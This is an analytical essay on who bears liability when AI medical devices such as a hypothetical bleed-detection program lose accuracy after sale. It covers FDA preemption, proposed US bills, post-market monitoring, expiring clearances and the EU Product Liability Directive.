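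The great advantage of FDA enforcement is that an inspector can examine a company's procedures before anyone is hurt. Preemption also doesn't limit what FDA can do to the maker of an approved device. A seizure or a public warning letter could cost a small company far more than one lawsuit. But the threat is weak without a clear rule to enforce, and for most AI devices no rule clearly requires accuracy checks. Enforcement that mainly punishes companies for failing to report known problems can also give them another reason not to look for problems.

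Shareholder suits may be the most underrated of these pressures, since they can penalize directors for failing to look for problems. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people because, on the facts alleged, the board had made no real effort to set up a system for overseeing food safety. A company that sells only diagnostic software depends on its accuracy much as an ice cream company depends on food safety.

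Shareholder suits against a board are hard to win, because the shareholder must show bad faith and not just poor judgment, and a board can meet its oversight duty with a fairly modest monitoring system. Investors in a listed company can also sue under securities law if it misled them about its product, but a company that has never measured its accuracy in hospitals may honestly say that it knows of no decline. Many AI makers are private start-ups whose investors often sit on the board, so those investors would have to accuse themselves.

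Nearly all these pressures on the maker of the bleed detector would have become much stronger once somebody discovered the missed bleeds. A hospital chain that asked for quarterly accuracy figures before buying would have pushed the maker to look for missed bleeds sooner.

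## Proposals to change who pays for harm

A change in the law could raise or lower the share of harm that every maker pays for, whether or not hospital buyers demand accuracy figures. Lawmakers and academics have proposed changes in both directions. Congress has not enacted any of the American proposals described here. Bills introduced in the Congress that began in January 2025 expire in early January 2027 unless they pass first.

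### Lowering the maker's share

In March 2026, Thomason and colleagues proposed a preemption clause limited to AI used in health care. One of them, Larry Bucshon, is a former vice chair of the House health subcommittee and now works at a law firm. They worry mainly about new state AI laws. By 2024, legislators in 45 states had introduced about 450 AI bills and passed 113 of them. Some state laws and bills would make developers file separate impact assessments or would let each patient refuse an AI tool, and most have no exception for medical devices.

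In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The health AI clause would be much narrower. States could still regulate how doctors use AI, and Congress would pair the clause with new, voluntary FDA pathways. Under the pathway for stand-alone software, the developer would be responsible for monitoring the product after sale, in partnership with hospitals where appropriate.

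The proposal has no draft wording and leaves open whether the clause would bar injury suits, so its effect on the maker's share is hard to predict. If Congress reused the word "requirements" from the 1976 clause, courts would probably follow *Riegel* and treat a jury's verdict as a requirement. Review on the new pathways might also set more detailed federal requirements than a 510(k) clearance does. Makers that patients can now sue under *Lohr* could then get the same protection as makers of approved devices.

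That would be a large loss for patients, and Congress could resolve conflicts among state statutes without imposing it. When Congress preempted state rules on nonprescription drugs in 1997, it added that the clause did not affect product liability suits. A health AI clause with a similar sentence would stop states from writing their own approval rules but leave the claim over the cleared bleed detector as it is now.

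A broader Senate draft raises the same question. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If the override reached ordinary negligence law, injured patients would be worse off than before unless they could sue under the new federal duty.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill addresses injury claims more explicitly and would shield AI developers from civil suits over errors that occur while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using the product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which summarizes how it built and tested the model, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known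 limits and failure modes, and update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. A developer would lose the protection for reckless or willful misconduct.

The RISE Act's immunity doesn't depend on how FDA authorized a product, so a cleared bleed detector would apparently qualify. For most medical AI, the Act would therefore cut the maker's share of liability far more than the current preemption clause does.

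Disclosure has some value to hospitals, but developers have to disclose only the failures they know about. A developer that never compares its software's flags with the final readings therefore has nothing to add to its documents and keeps its immunity, while one that does compare them can lose its immunity by publishing the result late.

The bill also assumes that a professional can catch the error. A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, but a radiologist who opens a scan hours late because the software left it in the ordinary queue had no earlier chance to correct the software. If Congress wants to trade immunity for openness, it could require makers to publish their product's accuracy in use, so that makers who didn't know it would lose their immunity.

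### Raising the maker's share

Democrats in Congress tried to reverse *Riegel* soon after the decision. Frank Pallone and Henry Waxman in the House and Edward Kennedy in the Senate introduced the 2009 version of the Medical Device Safety Act. It would have added a sentence stating that the preemption clause does not "modify or otherwise affect" suits for damages under state law, and would have applied that reading back to 1976. Congress never passed it.

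Such a law would matter most for approved devices, which account for only 21 entries on FDA's AI list. It would also end the argument that special controls bar injury claims, so Dexcom would have had to defend its glucose monitor on the merits. It would not affect implied preemption, so patients still couldn't sue over lies to FDA, and makers could still argue that they had no legal way to change the product.

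The best argument against the Medical Device Safety Act is still Scalia's reasoning in *Riegel* that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. This concern is serious when FDA has weighed the risk at issue, but weaker when a hospital's new scanner creates a problem that FDA never considered.

*Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a smaller change for devices in FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program. The program speeds up the review of promising products and lets makers collect some of their clinical data after the products go on sale. By August 2025, FDA had given nearly 1,200 products the breakthrough designation and had authorized at least 160 of them. In 2024, 42 of the 120 novel devices it authorized had the designation.

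Johnson argues that Congress shouldn't combine faster review with immunity from injury suits, because doing so weakens both FDA's control of new risks and the maker's incentive to manage them. The statute for the breakthrough devices program doesn't mention preemption, and Johnson expects at least some of these devices to remain protected from injury claims. If Congress doesn't loosen preemption for breakthrough devices, Johnson wants FDA to supervise them more closely during and after review.

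This is a fair bargain in principle, since patients take on more uncertainty in return for earlier access. But companies choose whether to apply, and a maker that expected to win premarket approval anyway might skip the program to keep its immunity. Patients would then wait longer for the device. The proposal would also change little for the many AI devices that FDA clears, because *Lohr* already lets patients sue over them.

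The AI LEAD Act could affect approved devices more than its sponsors may have intended. Senators Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025, shortly after a Senate hearing on chatbots and teenagers. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could help hospitals whose licenses favor the developer.

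The device clause restrains only states, so by its terms it would not bar a federal claim under the AI LEAD Act, even one over an approved device. There is some precedent for letting two federal laws operate side by side. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Supreme Court let a juice company sue a competitor under federal advertising law even though FDA regulates juice labels. But the Court noted that FDA doesn't approve those labels in advance, and a device maker would point out that FDA does approve device labels in a PMA. Congress should settle this in the bill, because otherwise makers and patients would spend years in court over whether makers of approved devices kept the protection *Riegel* gave them.

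The AI LEAD Act would end the dispute over whether software such as the cleared bleed detector is a product, but the patient would still face bigger problems. They would have to discover that the software had failed, obtain the maker's data and prove that an earlier reading would have prevented the disability.

Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, October 7, 2026), it would help third parties bring suits against developers of AI in general, not just medical AI. If the act does so by easing suits under state law, the makers of approved devices would keep their defense unless Congress also amended the device clause. If it creates a federal claim, it would raise the same question as the AI LEAD Act.

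A law of this kind could also affect medical products built on another company's general-purpose model. If the model's supplier were liable, it might stop serving medical customers, much as chemical companies stopped selling materials to implant makers. Congress could reduce that risk by making the company that designs and sells the finished device pay first.

### Requiring makers to look

FDA or Congress could also require makers to monitor their products without changing the rules on damages. FDA raised this possibility on August 18, 2026, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices such as a program that drafts radiology reports. The paper states that it is not guidance, does not propose a policy and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal authority. It wouldn't cover the bleed detector, which isn't generative,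 but its ideas about monitoring could apply to any diagnostic software.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts software functions by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The first axis has four levels: software that only informs, directs an action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts alone. A score for the risk of future heart disease would rank low on this axis, while a tool that tells a patient to go to the emergency room would rank higher. FDA might then ask for more evidence and closer monitoring as the risk increased.

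Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it is unclear how this grid relates to Classes I, II and III. The answer would affect injury suits as well as FDA's review. If FDA put the riskiest generative tools in Class III and required premarket approval, their makers would get the strongest protection from patients' claims.

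For monitoring after sale, the paper suggests repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for drift. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks how makers should detect changes another company makes to an underlying model.

Repeated benchmarks work well for that last problem, because a changed model can give different answers to the same test. They would not have helped with the bleed detector, because its code never changed. It would score the same on the same stored scans every year while it missed more and more bleeds at the hospital. The test would have to include new scans from the equipment hospitals use now to detect that decline.

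Sampling is slow to detect a drop in accuracy when the condition is rare. If clinicians reviewed 500 random head CTs each quarter and 1 percent showed a bleed, they would see about five bleeds a quarter. They would need almost three and a half years to collect the 69 bleeds required to confirm a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent.

The most important question in the paper is whether FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This fits FDA's description of the paper as part of the Trump administration's effort to bring medical products to market faster with AI. Lenz, who works for a law firm that advises device companies, reports that FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The danger for patients is that review would weaken immediately, while monitoring would improve only if FDA enforced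 it. Johnson's objection to combining faster review with immunity applies here too.

Even if FDA supports the idea, it may not act soon. Covington notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance years later.

### Who should do the monitoring

FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools they make.

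That is largely right for faults tied to a type of equipment, but less convincing for changes specific to one hospital. Providers also have an obvious interest in the question, because a patient's lawyer can't accuse a hospital of neglecting a duty that falls on the maker. A better rule would require the maker to run the comparison and the hospital to supply the diagnoses and report changes in equipment.

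The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and health care systems, accepts that risk should influence the evidence FDA asks for and monitoring after sale. But it opposes using the grid to decide a device's class or route to market, and warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". It also wants FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it.

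The Chamber's warning about boundaries is sensible. Keeping the grid separate from the device classes would probably leave more makers open to injury suits, because fewer devices would need premarket approval. The Chamber and the providers disagree most about human review. A maker would face lighter requirements because a doctor was there to catch mistakes, and after an injury the maker could blame the doctor for missing one.

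Device companies have also questioned how much monitoring is necessary. MedTech Dive reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association told FDA that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. The bleed detector is locked, so it can't adapt when the hospital buys a new scanner. The association is right that software that keeps learning creates additional risks, but locked software isn't safe to leave unmonitored.

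In its December 2025 comments to FDA, the American Hospital Association proposed a more streamlined clearance for makers that submit detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, according to the trade magazine 24x7. This would give companies a commercial reason to promise monitoring, but little reason to keep the promise unless FDA could later withdraw some benefit.

### Clearances that expire

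A 510(k) clearance now lasts indefinitely. An expiry date would penalize makers that fail to show that their products are as accurate in hospitals as they were in testing. A maker might get three years to produce that evidence. Without it, the clearance would lapse and the maker would have to stop selling the product. Congress would probably have to change the device law to allow this.

Such a clearance would give the maker a reason to measure its product's accuracy, since a company that never did so would lose the product, but it wouldn't change the share of harm that the maker pays for. The automatic deadline matters because regulators find it hard to withdraw something that patients and doctors already use. In February 2008, FDA approved the cancer drug Avastin for breast cancer on the condition that further trials confirm its benefit. The trials were disappointing, but the manufacturer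 fought the withdrawal, and FDA didn't revoke its approval for that use until November 2011.

The burden would fall hardest on small companies and on products for rare conditions. Fifty hospitals that each did 20 scans a day would need nearly two years to supply 69 cases of a condition that appeared in only one scan in 10,000. Hospitals could lose a useful product with little warning because its maker ran out of time or money. FDA could reduce this problem by granting extensions for rare conditions, though frequent extensions would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

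Periodic renewal can burden makers with paperwork. The European Union's 2017 device law limited certificates to five years, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing that limit to reduce the burden on makers. A renewal that required only accuracy figures from hospitals would cost less than a full review.

### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union already holds makers strictly liable for defective products, and its new Product Liability Directive extends those rules to software. The EU adopted the directive in October 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products put on the market after that date, so the previous rules still apply to a detector a hospital bought in 2025, unless its maker later modifies it substantially.

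| Issue | Usual American position | New EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether stand-alone software is a product | Courts disagree | It is, even if it runs on the maker's own servers |
| When the product has to be safe | When it left the maker's hands | Also afterwards, while the maker can still supply updates |
| How the patient gets the maker's records | Through discovery, after a judge accepts the complaint | By court order, once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible |
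| What happens if the hospital was also at fault | In many states the maker may owe only its own share | The maker owes the patient the full amount |
| Whether a regulator's authorization bars the claim | Usually yes for approved devices, and usually no for cleared ones | It does not |

The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but courts must sometimes presume the defect or the causal link. They presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that it is likely. The directive's introduction gives medical devices and machine learning as examples of such complexity. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

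The directive's rule on updates comes closest to covering drift. If a product is defective because it lacked an update needed to keep it safe, a maker that controls the software can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after sale. Retraining the bleed detector for new scanners would be such an update. The directive doesn't itself require makers to issue updates.

The maker's ignorance would also be a poor defense. A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone, not just the company, to discover the defect, although member states may limit this exemption. Comparing flags with final readings is a well-known method, so a maker that never tried it could hardly argue that the defect was undiscoverable.

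European device law further strengthens the patient's position because it already requires makers to actively and systematically collect data on each product's performance throughout its lifetime. A patient could argue that a maker that collected nothing had broken a mandatory safety rule, so the court should presume a defect. The maker would reply that the rule concerns company procedures, not product safety, and courts will have to decide which reading is right.

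If a European hospital bought the bleed detector in 2027 and changed its scanner two years later, a patient whose bleed was then missed would have a considerably better case than under most American law. The court could order the maker to hand over its accuracy figures for the new scanner. If the maker had none, the patient could ask the hospital for its records and try to show that the software had started missing more bleeds, since a single missed bleed wouldn't be enough. With that evidence, the patient could rely on the presumptions for much of the rest of the case.

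Makers object that the presumptions could nearly reverse the burden of proof for complicated software, since a patient can nearly always say that a machine-learning model is too hard to explain. The objection has some merit, although the patient must first show that a defect is likely. A start-up with few assets might also avoid the European market. But European courts usually award much less than American juries, and in many countries the loser pays the winner's legal costs, which discourages patients from suing. The maker's expected share of the harm might therefore rise less than the directive's text suggests.

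European liability could indirectly benefit American patients. A company that builds a monitoring system in response to it can extend that system to American hospitals cheaply. The company would then have accuracy figures for each scanner model in both markets, and an American patient's lawyer could ask for them.
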